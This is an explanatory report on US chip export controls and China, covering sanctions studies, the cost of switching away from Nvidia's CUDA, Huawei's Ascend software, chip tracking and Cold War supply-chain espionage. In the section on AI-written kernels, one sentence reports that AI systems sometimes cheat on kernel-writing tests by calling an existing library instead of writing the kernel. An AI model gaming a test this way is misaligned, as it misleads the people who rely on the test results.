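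The affected firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent. Their imports of the same goods from the whole world fell by 55.4 per cent, so other countries replaced only part of the American supply. Research spending rose by 49.1 per cent compared with the other group, and patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Applications rose in fields both related and unrelated to the controlled goods. Most of the response came from private firms. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 per cent.

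When the economists matched each affected firm with a very similar one, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Officials also chose the 18 dropped categories based on how useful the goods were to the military, how much the United States exported and whether China could buy them elsewhere, rather than at random. The two groups of firms may therefore have worked in fields with different prospects.

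Liu and colleagues also found that Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods filed 361 per cent more patents related to those goods, but from a low base. The increase was only 0.07 patents per supplier a year, or roughly from 2 to 9 patents a year for every 100 suppliers. The economists had to identify the suppliers using tax invoices from 2014, seven years after the rule. Some firms may have become suppliers only because they had developed a substitute, which would make the effect on existing suppliers look larger than it was.

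Jaya Wen, one of the economists, discussed this research in Blanding and Wen's 2026 Harvard Business School article, *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge*. The title goes well beyond the evidence because the data end in 2013, before any of the current chip controls.

### Firms on the Entity List

Studies of the Entity List cover restrictions closer to the present controls, but they contradict one another. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), matched 182 Chinese firms on the list to a patent database and compared those added from 2013 onwards with similar firms in the same sectors. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9 per cent, or by 14.0 per cent when patents were weighted by how often later patents cited them.

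All of the decline in patent filings came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. On some measures, other firms filed more. After being listed, firms worked less with American inventors and more with those in richer Asian economies such as Japan and South Korea. This fits the Defense Science Board's argument that know-how matters more than products, because these firms lost collaborators as well as supplies. Firms that already had large patent collections were less affected.

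The damage to business was much greater. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) followed 149 listed firms between 2012 and 2024. Relative to similar firms, their revenue fell by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and total assets by 36 per cent. Their solvency, or ability to meet their debts, did not change significantly. But the study included only firms that kept publishing accounts for at least three years after listing, so it would miss many that went bankrupt. It also covers only about an eighth of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list, and they were mostly far smaller than Huawei.

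Two other studies found that listing increased innovation. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) reported more patents and research among companies traded on mainland Chinese stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025), a paper marked as very preliminary, found the same for 46 traded companies, whose research spending rose by roughly 200 to 250 million yuan a year. Companies that imported the same American goods as the listed ones also did more research and filed more patents.

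Some of the apparent effect of listing on the 46 companies' patents may simply reflect a gap between listed companies and others. On average, the companies that ended up on the list filed about twice as many patents. The paper's equation for patents adjusts for differences between industries and years, but apparently not for lasting differences between individual companies.

### Why the results differ

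| Study | Rule | Firms affected | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on military uses | Importers of controlled goods | 2000–2013 | Research spending +49.1%, patents +41.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Listed firms that regularly filed patents | 2006–2021 | Patents −9.9%, or −14.0% adjusted for quality |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List | 149 listed firms that kept publishing accounts | 2012–2024 | Revenue −58%, employment −33%, assets −36% |
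| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | Entity List | 46 listed firms traded on stock exchanges | To 2023 | More research spending and patents |
| Zhang and colleagues | Entity List | Listed firms traded on stock exchanges | 2017–2022 | More research spending and patents |

The 2007 rule cut firms off from particular goods, but they could still work with American engineers and buy everything else. Entity List firms usually cannot receive any goods or technology covered by US export rules without a licence, and many foreign partners avoid them altogether. Losing one component gives a firm good reason to develop a replacement, but a firm that loses most of its foreign suppliers, partners and customers may be too busy trying to survive to do so.

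The two datasets also cover different lengths of time after the restrictions began. The data on the 2007 rule include six years after it took effect, while many of the firms in the World Bank's data were added to the list in 2018 or 2019 and were followed for only two or three years. A joint project with Americans can collapse in that time, but replacing it with a Chinese one often takes longer.

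Publicly traded companies can raise money on the stock market and probably hold more patents than most firms on the list, so they should cope better. This could explain why studies limited to them report more favourable results. Some studies also measure research intensity, the share of revenue a firm spends on research. A firm whose revenue falls by 58 per cent more than doubles its research intensity just by keeping its research budget the same.

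A firm's revenue can therefore shrink while its innovation grows. A listed firm's Chinese suppliers can also grow while the firm itself is harmed. Albertson and colleagues found that listed firms' cost of goods sold fell by 44 per cent. Suppose a firm spent 75 on American parts and 25 on Chinese ones before it was listed. If its purchases fall by the same 44 per cent and it now buys only from Chinese suppliers, their sales to it rise from 25 to 56. If those sales had started at 70, they would fall to 56. Chinese suppliers therefore gain most from customers that relied heavily on imports, provided the suppliers can make the missing parts.

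Investors seem to have expected such gains. Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that in the 11 trading days around the news of a listing, the Chinese suppliers' shares rose about 3.5 per cent and the American suppliers' fell about 2.7 per cent. The Chinese suppliers later became slightly more profitable.

Despite the new orders, the direct suppliers' patents fell. The paper's abstract reports an increase among suppliers, but its detailed results show one only among other companies in the suppliers' industries. The economists think direct suppliers may have had less reason to innovate once their foreign competitors were gone. The World Bank study found that patents rose modestly in fields whose inventions the sanctioned fields draw on, and fell in fields that draw on the sanctioned ones.

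### Why patents are a poor guide to chipmaking

A patent makes an invention public, but much of what a chip factory needs to know is how to keep hundreds of steps working together, and firms have good reason to keep that secret. SMIC could double its yield without filing a patent. And although Huawei filed a patent on EUV lithography in 2022, China still cannot make chips with EUV.

Patent counts also depend on what researchers include. The study of the 2007 rule counts utility models, a lesser kind of patent for smaller improvements, while the World Bank study leaves them out. Chinese applicants filed nearly 1.6 million patent applications in 2022, up from fewer than 140,000 a year in the 1990s. Only about 120,000 of the 2022 applications were filed abroad. With so many applications, a 40 per cent rise could reflect anything from a major advance to a change in filing habits. Liu and colleagues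 tried to exclude copies of foreign inventions by counting only patents that China later granted. They still found an increase, though granted patents are only more likely to cover new inventions, not necessarily useful ones.

Companies also file patents where they expect to sell. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in restricted fields relative to other fields. This probably reflects weaker sales prospects in China rather than a decline in American invention. The study attributes a fall in Chinese applications abroad to the shrinking American market for Chinese firms.

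*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) links 6.4 million patents to scientific papers that use the same technical phrases, to trace which countries' science Chinese inventors draw on. This is a closer measure of self-reliance than a simple patent count. But China could do all its own research and still be unable to make a lens for a lithography machine. The share of equipment bought domestically, yields and the number of good chips produced are better measures of chipmaking, although Chinese companies keep much of this information secret.

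### Settled policy or new urgency?

Allen thinks self-reliance is settled policy that no change in American rules would persuade China to give up, and that selling more equipment would only give Chinese engineers more to learn from. Shivakumar and colleagues accept that the policy is old but think it was failing for lack of willing buyers until the controls created them. They note that Chinese chip production fell by 9.8 per cent in 2022 following the controls, but this figure is weak support because the controls on the whole country began only in October, after most of that year's output.

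The two views overlap. Allen agrees that the controls made Chinese companies and officials keener to support local equipment makers, but doubts that this was enough. The evidence fits a combination of the two views. Beijing provided the goal and most of the money, while fear of being cut off made chipmakers more willing to buy Chinese machines. That willingness probably helped most in etching and deposition, where Chinese companies already had machines to sell. In lithography, losing foreign machines and expertise may have hurt China more than the extra customers helped.

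No one yet knows how much of the shift would have happened without the controls. A good test would compare orders for controlled and uncontrolled machines that are about equally hard to make. Faster gains by Chinese suppliers in the controlled machines would point to denial, while equal gains would make Chinese government policy the likelier cause. But Washington tends to control the machines that are hardest to make, so comparable pairs are difficult to find. Chinese firms also switch away from unrestricted goods because they fear future controls, as YMTC's early switch shows, so the comparison might understate the effect of the controls.

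Factories' purchasing records could also show whether Chinese machines won orders on price and quality, because of a government quota, or because managers expected another ban. Original budgets for the national chip fund and similar programmes would show how much spending Beijing had planned before 2018 and how much it added afterwards.

The most direct test would be to restore supply and see what Chinese buyers chose. The H200 licences were a partial test, but Beijing cut it short by restricting imports. That decision shows that the government now values self-reliance above immediate access to better chips, but not whether it would have made the same choice before the controls.

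## Why is it hard to stop using Nvidia's software?

Nvidia's chips run programs written with CUDA, the company's own programming system, and CUDA programs do not run on other companies' chips. A Chinese developer who switches from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's therefore also has to replace or adapt a lot of software. Economists call this lock-in. Changing suppliers costs more than staying because the developer's tools, code and skills fit only the current one. Even so, several Chinese companies trained or ran large models on Chinese chips in 2026.

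### What CUDA consists of

People use the name CUDA loosely for several layers of software. The lowest is a programming language based on C and C++, with a compiler that turns programs into instructions for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia released it in 2007 to let scientists use graphics cards for general calculation.

Libraries of kernels sit above the language. Kernels are short programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and Nvidia's engineers have spent years making them fast. Another library, NCCL, passes data between chips that work together.

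Most AI developers work one level higher, in a framework such as PyTorch. They write a few lines of Python, and PyTorch calls the right kernels. McMahon writes in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* that a standard PyTorch installation sets itself up for Nvidia chips, and that PyTorch's developers test new features on CUDA first.

The last part of the system is the programmers who use it. Someone with a CUDA problem can usually find a person online who has already solved it. When McMahon compared Nvidia's and Huawei's developer forums in 2025, Nvidia's had several discussions from the previous few days, while the latest posts on Huawei's were months old.

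The Soviet bloc copied IBM's architecture to run IBM's programs, but Nvidia has blocked attempts to run CUDA programs on other chips through translation software, according to TechRadar's *Brave or foolhardy?*. Huawei instead aims for compatibility with PyTorch, a framework one layer above CUDA. Its torch_npu adapter lets PyTorch code run on its Ascend chips. The Brussels think tank Bruegel argues that this removes the biggest obstacle to switching, since developers can keep the framework they know. But it doesn't guarantee that their code will run fast.

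### Why code can run slowly on another chip

Matrix multiplication shows the problem. A chip can hold only a small part of a large matrix next to its arithmetic units, so a kernel divides the result into square tiles and works on one at a time. To multiply two matrices of n × n numbers using tiles b numbers wide, the chip has to read about 2n³/b numbers from memory. For matrices 4,096 numbers wide:

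tiles of 256: 2 × 4,096³ ÷ 256 ≈ 540 million numbers

tiles of 64: 2 × 4,096³ ÷ 64 ≈ 2.1 billion numbers

Suppose the arithmetic takes 100 microseconds with either tile size. With the large tiles, reading the data takes 90 microseconds, and because the chip can read and calculate at the same time, the whole job takes about 100. With the small tiles, reading takes 360 microseconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for most of that time. The answer is still correct, but the job takes about 3.6 times as long.

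The best tile size depends on the chip's internal memory, which differs between Nvidia and Huawei chips. An Ascend chip also has separate units for matrix arithmetic, other arithmetic and moving data, and the programmer has to keep them all busy. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei study, calculated the fastest possible time for 1,060 test cases on an Ascend chip. In 63 per cent of them, the limit was how fast the chip could move data.

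Huawei has already tuned common operations like matrix multiplication. New operations are harder to tune, and AI developers keep inventing them. DeepSeek's V4 models use a form of attention (the operation that relates each piece of text to earlier pieces) that looks up only the most relevant pieces. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, measured performance while training the largest V4 model on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The two main matrix multiplication kernels kept the matrix unit busy 85 to 95 per cent of the time. One attention kernel took up 17 per cent of the computing time, more than any other, but the chip's arithmetic units were working for less than a tenth of that time. The kernel mostly moved data and worked out which data to fetch next.

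With the publicly available software, the whole training job used 11.67 per cent of the chips' theoretical arithmetic speed. The institute's engineers raised this to 34.22 per cent by rewriting kernels and changing how the chips shared the work. A company that stopped once its code ran correctly would have needed about three times as many chips for the same work.

### The switching sum

A buyer should switch if the yearly benefits, added up over the years it expects to use the new chips, exceed the one-off cost of porting (adapting its software):

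years × (price saving + lower risk of being cut off − efficiency loss) > porting cost

The numbers below are invented. In this example, the new chips are 30 per cent cheaper for the same rated performance, but less efficient software costs the buyer 20 per cent of its current spending. The buyer also has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing access to Nvidia, which would cost it half a year's spending.

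| | Large buyer | Small buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on Nvidia chips | $1,000 million | $5 million |
| Price saving | $300 million | $1.5 million |
| Lower risk of being cut off | $50 million | $0.25 million |
| Efficiency loss | −$200 million | −$1 million |
| Yearly gain from switching | $150 million | $0.75 million |
| Porting cost | $60 million | $3 million |
| Time to recover the porting cost | about 5 months | 4 years |

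The large buyer would spend enough on porting to pay 150 engineers $200,000 a year for two years. The small buyer would spend enough to pay ten engineers for 18 months. That is far more relative to its size, because a kernel takes as long to write for a hundred chips as for a hundred thousand. The small buyer's chips might be out of date before it recovered the money, so it would probably stay with Nvidia.

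The assumed price saving is generous to Huawei. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, published in 2025 by ITIF, an American think tank that opposes broad chip controls, reports that analysts expected the Ascend 910C to match Nvidia's H100 at 60 to 70 per cent of the cost. But among newer chips, Nvidia's do much more arithmetic per dollar, according to Epoch AI's figures. Without any price saving, even the large buyer would lose $150 million a year by switching. This helps explain why few Chinese companies switched while they could still buy Nvidia's best chips.

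Denial prevents a buyer from staying with Nvidia, so the buyer has to compare porting its software with going without the chips. Suppose the small buyer's computing brings in $8 million a year. The same work would cost $4.5 million a year on the new chips (5 − 1.5 + 1), leaving $3.5 million. The buyer would then recover its porting cost in about ten months instead of four years, or in 18 months if the new chips were no cheaper. A company that can still rent or smuggle Nvidia chips can keep using Nvidia to some extent, so the November 2026 rule on remote access should push more Chinese companies to port their software.

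If Nvidia chips become available again, the buyer will have already paid to move its software to Chinese chips and will consider only the yearly costs. It may therefore keep using Chinese chips that it would never have chosen if Nvidia's had been available from the start.

### Huawei's alternative to CUDA

Huawei has been developing CANN, its equivalent of CUDA, since at least 2019, and also has its own framework, MindSpore. In February 2025 an intern who had spent six months programming Ascend chips called the experience "a road full of pitfalls" in a widely read post quoted by McMahon. Solutions were hard to find online, and some problems required help from Huawei's engineers. The PyTorch adapter also caused trouble. Huawei maintains it outside PyTorch's main code, so a change to PyTorch can break it without anyone noticing beforehand.

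Huawei sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help move their code to CANN, taking on part of the porting work. Nvidia had given scientists similar help in CUDA's early years. The developers of an image generator trained on 224 Chinese Hygon accelerators also relied on the supplier's engineers, according to the *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026).

In August 2025 Huawei announced that it would make CANN open source, so outsiders could read and improve the code. It set up a technical committee that September, according to Huawei's *Ascend* (2025). By February 2026 the company claimed four million Ascend developers (GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026)), but that total is a poor measure of how many do serious work on the chips.

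DeepSeek's contributions are better evidence. On 30 September 2026, it released support for Huawei's Ascend chips in its main kernel libraries, including those for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes an exchange in which Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek cannot get elsewhere, and DeepSeek supplies the engineering that makes them useful. Shan and Patel already consider Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Other companies can use the released code for free, which should reduce porting costs most for small buyers.

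### Training and serving models on Chinese chips

Serving a model, or inference, is easier to move to new chips than training. A serving system can run many separate copies of a model, while a large training run needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, and had gone back to Nvidia for training. In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as successful in inference but struggling with training.

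By the end of 2026 there were several examples of both:

| Model | Developer | Chips | Work done on them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 50,000 Chinese accelerators | All training | Chi and Xu |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | All training, and serving | Chi and Xu |
| Seed-OSS | ByteDance | Chinese chips, number not given | Pre-training, the first and largest stage | Chi and Xu |
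| GLM-5.3-Flash | Zhipu | 100,000 Chinese chips | Serving | China.org.cn |
| V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Ascend 950s, number not given | Serving | TechNode |

The training examples come from *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, which has an interest in presenting China as self-reliant. The article reports no costs or failed attempts and makes no comparisons with Nvidia. The examples show that Chinese companies can complete large training runs on Chinese chips, but not whether they would if they had a choice.

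China Telecom and Huawei also adjusted Xing4.1's design to suit the Ascend, which is strong at matrix arithmetic but weaker at other kinds. This and changes to the training software raised training speed by 15 to 30 per cent. A model designed around one chip will probably run less well on others, so such adjustments could eventually lock developers in to Huawei.

The evidence on serving is more detailed. Zhipu tested GLM-5.3-Flash anonymously on two international platforms, where it processed more than 60 trillion tokens (fragments of text) on Chinese chips, according to China.org.cn's *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026). On 1 December DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950s. Over two hours of real traffic, users typically waited 0.28 seconds for an answer to begin and then received about 138 tokens a second, according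 to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The wait was short partly because DeepSeek had already processed and cached most of the input. These speeds are good enough for a commercial service, but we can't tell from them how many chips were needed.

Zhipu is still spending heavily to adapt its software to Chinese chips and write kernels for them. It raised about $5 billion in September, partly for this work, according to 杨 (2026), in *智谱宣布完成约 50 亿美元融资*. *揭秘智谱的国产卡训练管线* puts Zhipu's team for training on Chinese chips at 150 people, but it is a self-published column on Eastmoney and therefore a weak source.

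DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next big model, V5, mainly on Ascend 950s in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). That would be a better test than the 2026 examples, because DeepSeek competes with the world's best models and has reportedly failed at this once before.

### Can AI do the porting?

AI systems are well suited to writing kernels because kernels are short and a computer can check their answers and speed. In *AscendCraft* (January 2026), an AI system wrote correct Ascend code for about nine in ten of 52 fairly standard kernels. Gao and colleagues cite another system that raised the share of correct kernels from 11 to 83 per cent by learning from its earlier attempts. They also warn that AI systems sometimes cheat on such tests, for example by calling an existing library instead of writing the kernel.

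Making kernels fast is harder. *AscendGYM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models could speed up 17 working Ascend kernels taken from real training and serving jobs. About 70 per cent of the combinations of model and coding tool averaged a speed-up of less than 1.2 times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 achieved 1.69 times with one coding tool but only 1.05 with another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at its best, more than doubled the speed of seven kernels. The starting code came from established Ascend libraries, so some kernels may have had little room for improvement. But these were the easiest of the benchmark's 48 kernels, and results for complex attention kernels are not yet available.

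In *ForgeTrain*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write complete training frameworks from scratch. The two frameworks for Huawei's Ascend chips were 15.5 and 33.2 per cent more efficient than the existing software, while the gains on Nvidia's H100 were between 4.7 and 17.7 per cent. This suggests that the existing Ascend software had more room for improvement, although the tests on the two chips used different models. A Chinese AI model, GLM-5.2, wrote one of the Ascend frameworks used for a full training run, and this too outperformed the existing software. China could therefore automate some of this work without access to American AI.

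These results don't yet cover the hardest work. The models trained in the Ascend tests had at most about a billion parameters, while DeepSeek's largest model has 1.6 trillion. The agents could also copy from a working framework that human engineers had already written for Ascend, and check their results against it.

AI has probably made routine porting much cheaper, and small buyers should benefit most. If it cut the small buyer's porting cost from $3 million to $1 million, the buyer would recover the money in 16 months instead of four years, even if it could still buy Nvidia's chips. Large developers will still need specialists for new operations and very large training runs, and AI can't fix slow memory or a chip shortage.

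### Sell to keep developers on CUDA, or deny?

Some Americans want to sell chips to China so that its developers keep using CUDA. Castro (2026) argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that companies cannot plan around technology that the next rule change might take away. Chinese developers who once preferred American chips are therefore designing for Chinese ones, and their purchases help pay for Huawei's research. Castro is a vice-president of ITIF, whose supporters include corporations.

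A 2026 commentary from the Asia Society, an American non-profit, argues that this view "gets the problem exactly backward". China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips long before the controls, so selling to it would not keep it dependent. The controls were meant to force its companies to use worse chips while AI was growing rapidly. The commentary adds that the chips are valuable to China now because its developers need large amounts of reasonably good computing to serve customers around the world. Demand overwhelmed Zhipu's servers, for example, and the company had to cut daily new subscriptions to its coding product to a fifth of their previous number. Those the commentary criticises include Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, who would control only the most advanced technology.

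Castro accepts that the controls have delayed Chinese companies and left them with worse technology, but thinks this will not matter if China ends up with a self-sustaining industry. He also believes that much of China's computing power is going unused, which seems to conflict with the shortages that Chinese companies report. In December 2026 the founder of MiniMax, another Chinese developer, called limited computing power the biggest constraint on his company's latest model, according to Chi and Xu. Both could be true if the idle chips are in the wrong places or too hard to program.

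The case for selling was stronger before Chinese developers began to port their software. Their difficulties in 2025 show that they depended on CUDA, and many would probably have put off porting if they could have kept buying Nvidia's best chips. By late 2026 the largest developers had already done much of the work. New sales would not undo it, and developers can use both Nvidia's chips and Chinese ones, as DeepSeek does with DeepInfer, which supports both. Beijing's limits on H200 imports weaken the case further, because Chinese companies can't stay with Nvidia if Beijing won't let them buy its chips. Selling might still keep smaller companies on CUDA, since many of them have not yet ported their software, but they buy only a small share of the chips.

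## What does a supplier gain from a rival's dependence, and lose when it ends?

A Chinese developer that keeps using Nvidia's chips and software remains dependent on an American supplier. This dependence brings the United States revenue, and may also give it information about China's AI industry and the power to cut off that industry's supply. Using that power usually means losing some of that information.

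### Watching and cutting off

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states get this kind of power from networks that private companies build. Businesses tend to converge on a few hubs because sharing one is cheaper. By 2016, for example, about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries sent payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels. A state that governs a hub can collect information on what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe every inmate. The state can also stop or punish others' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

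Both effects need a hub that others cannot easily avoid, and a state with physical or legal authority over it. The state also needs domestic laws and agencies that can make the hub's operator hand over information, if it wants to watch others, or refuse customers, if it wants to cut them off. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States collected huge amounts of data from American internet companies and cables, but it had no institution that could make those companies shut other countries out. It could both watch others and cut them off through SWIFT, although it needed European agreement to cut anyone off. Neither effect works well in the oil market, where buyers have many sellers to choose from.

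AI chips fit the chokepoint half of the theory well, because very few companies can make the best ones and the foreign direct product rule gives Washington authority over factories abroad. The panopticon effect is much weaker. A bank uses SWIFT for every payment, but a chip sends nothing back to its seller after the sale unless someone has designed it to. Renting chips is closer to SWIFT, because the data centre's operator can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long. The November 2026 rule on remote access therefore pushes Chinese developers out of the data centres where outsiders could most easily have observed them.

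Whenever a state cuts off a customer it has been watching, it loses a source of information about that customer. After the European Union made SWIFT disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks in 2012, those banks' messages stopped appearing in the records that the US Treasury had been searching since 2001.

### Crypto AG

The most successful known case of spying through sales involved Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, each owned half of the company from June 1970, and the CIA owned all of it from June 1994, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. They hid their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. Swissinfo's *Investigation opened into Swiss encryption firm linked to CIA* reports that the company made both secure machines and weakened ones whose codes the two agencies could break. Crypto AG sold to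 some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan. In the 1980s its machines reportedly accounted for about 40 per cent of the foreign messages that American code-breakers processed.

The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto, because they suspected its Western connections. The scheme therefore did not directly reach the two rivals Washington most wanted to understand.

Using the information also put the source at risk. In 1986 President Reagan publicly cited intercepted messages as proof that Libya had ordered the bombing of a Berlin nightclub. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines too, and in 1992 it arrested one of the company's salesmen. The BND sold its share soon afterwards. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), Swiss intelligence knew from 1993 who owned the company and used that knowledge to decrypt foreign messages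 itself, without telling the responsible minister. The public learned the full story only in 2020.

A cipher machine is an unusually good product to spy through because its owner uses it to send secrets by radio or cable, where an intelligence agency can intercept them. An AI chip's calculations normally stay inside the data centre, so a supplier learns much less from selling a rival a million AI chips than from selling it a few hundred cipher machines.

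### The Farewell affair

Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer whom the French codenamed "Farewell", gave France a list of the technology Moscow wanted. Weiss, in *Duping the Soviets*, a 1996 article for the CIA's journal, writes that Vetrov supplied 4,000 documents and that France told the United States about him in 1981. The documents named more than 200 KGB officers who collected technology in the West and showed that they had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of their targets. Western governments then expelled or exposed about 200 officers and their sources. The list came from a spy rather than from trade, but it revealed so much because the Soviet Union relied on Western technology.

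Gus Weiss, who worked on President Reagan's National Security Council staff, says that in January 1982 he proposed supplying the KGB with items from its own list, altered to pass inspection and fail later. He believed the plan would succeed even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would then distrust everything they had stolen. He claims that altered chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines ended up on a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

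Weiss had an obvious interest in calling his own idea a success, and he gives no figures for the damage. A more dramatic version, in which sabotaged software blew up a Siberian pipeline in 1982, comes mainly from a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, another former Reagan official. Former Soviet officials have denied it. The journalist Alex French investigated the story, and *the secret history of cold war* (2020), a summary of his article for Wired, concedes that the operation "gets murky on close examination".

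Because the Soviets were stealing Western goods, Weiss wanted them to distrust those goods. A company that sells openly wants its customers to trust what it sells, and stories like his give them a reason to look for another supplier.

### What can a chip seller know?

Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold, who first bought them and where it shipped them. The US government learns more from licence applications. But many of the first buyers are server makers that resell the chips, and Nvidia and the government may be unable to trace them after that. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

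The seller therefore knows least about smuggled chips, which are the main ones Washington wants to find. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nanos, Patel and Sherman's estimate is about twice as high, though it may cover a longer period.

A chip that could prove its location would help. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared several methods in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) and preferred "pings" backed up by inspections. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a digital signature that only it should be able to produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time the answer takes gives a maximum distance:

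maximum distance in km = 200 × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A slow response is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because a congested network can make a nearby chip look distant, so inspectors would have to visit to find out.

Smugglers could keep a chip offline, and the regulator would know only that it had stopped responding. Someone who copied the chip's secret key could respond in its place from another location. Even a working check would miss a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, because it shows where a chip is but not who is using it. The CSET researchers think the system would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that its shortcomings have received too little attention. *The AI Arms Race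 Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have already demonstrated a check on Nvidia's H100 that uses signal delay.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Under the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had diverted a chip to a banned destination.

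Instead of pings, the department could accept on-site audits or, under the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), certificates from American companies that keep control of the chips. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill provides for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, which could give a smuggler time to move evidence before the auditors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection follows from the bill's text.

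The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Since December 2025 it has had a tool called Fleet Intelligence that lets customers monitor their own chips and could indicate which country the chips are in.

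In early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. The package also includes the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. Beijing denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

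### The H20 dispute

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, less than three months after the Chip Security Act was first introduced. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who had said Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It published no evidence that Nvidia's H20 chip contained either. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied that the company's chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and should not have any, because hackers could exploit them.

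The bill therefore gave Beijing an argument against American chips before any law required a tracker. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, so the complaint may have been partly a pretext. But Nvidia could not fully disprove it, because customers have no practical way to check billions of transistors for a hidden function.

Location checks would add little to what Washington knows about legal sales to China, because they would only confirm that a licensed H200 was in China. They would be more useful in countries such as Malaysia, where chips might go missing. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, argues that checks would let American companies export more, because officials could approve sales that now carry too much risk of smuggling. This argument is most convincing for sales to buyers who have no strong reason to fear American surveillance.

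Farrell and Newman expected states that feared becoming targets to leave networks or rebuild them, citing China's reaction to the 2018 ZTE ban. But they also expected states to stay as long as leaving was worse for them than staying. Most governments kept using American internet services after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, because they had no comparable alternative. Visible surveillance is much riskier for the supplier when the customer is already building a substitute, as China was by 2025.

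### China's leverage over rare earths

The United States depends on China too. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals needed for the strong magnets in cars, missiles and industrial machines. On 4 April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. In May China exported about three-quarters less magnet material than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it was short of magnets.

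Washington then eased some of its chip controls. In early July it lifted the restrictions on chip design software that it had imposed on China in May. Later that month it agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, a decision the commerce secretary linked to the magnet deal. Nvidia had also been lobbying hard for those sales, so the magnets may not have been the only reason.

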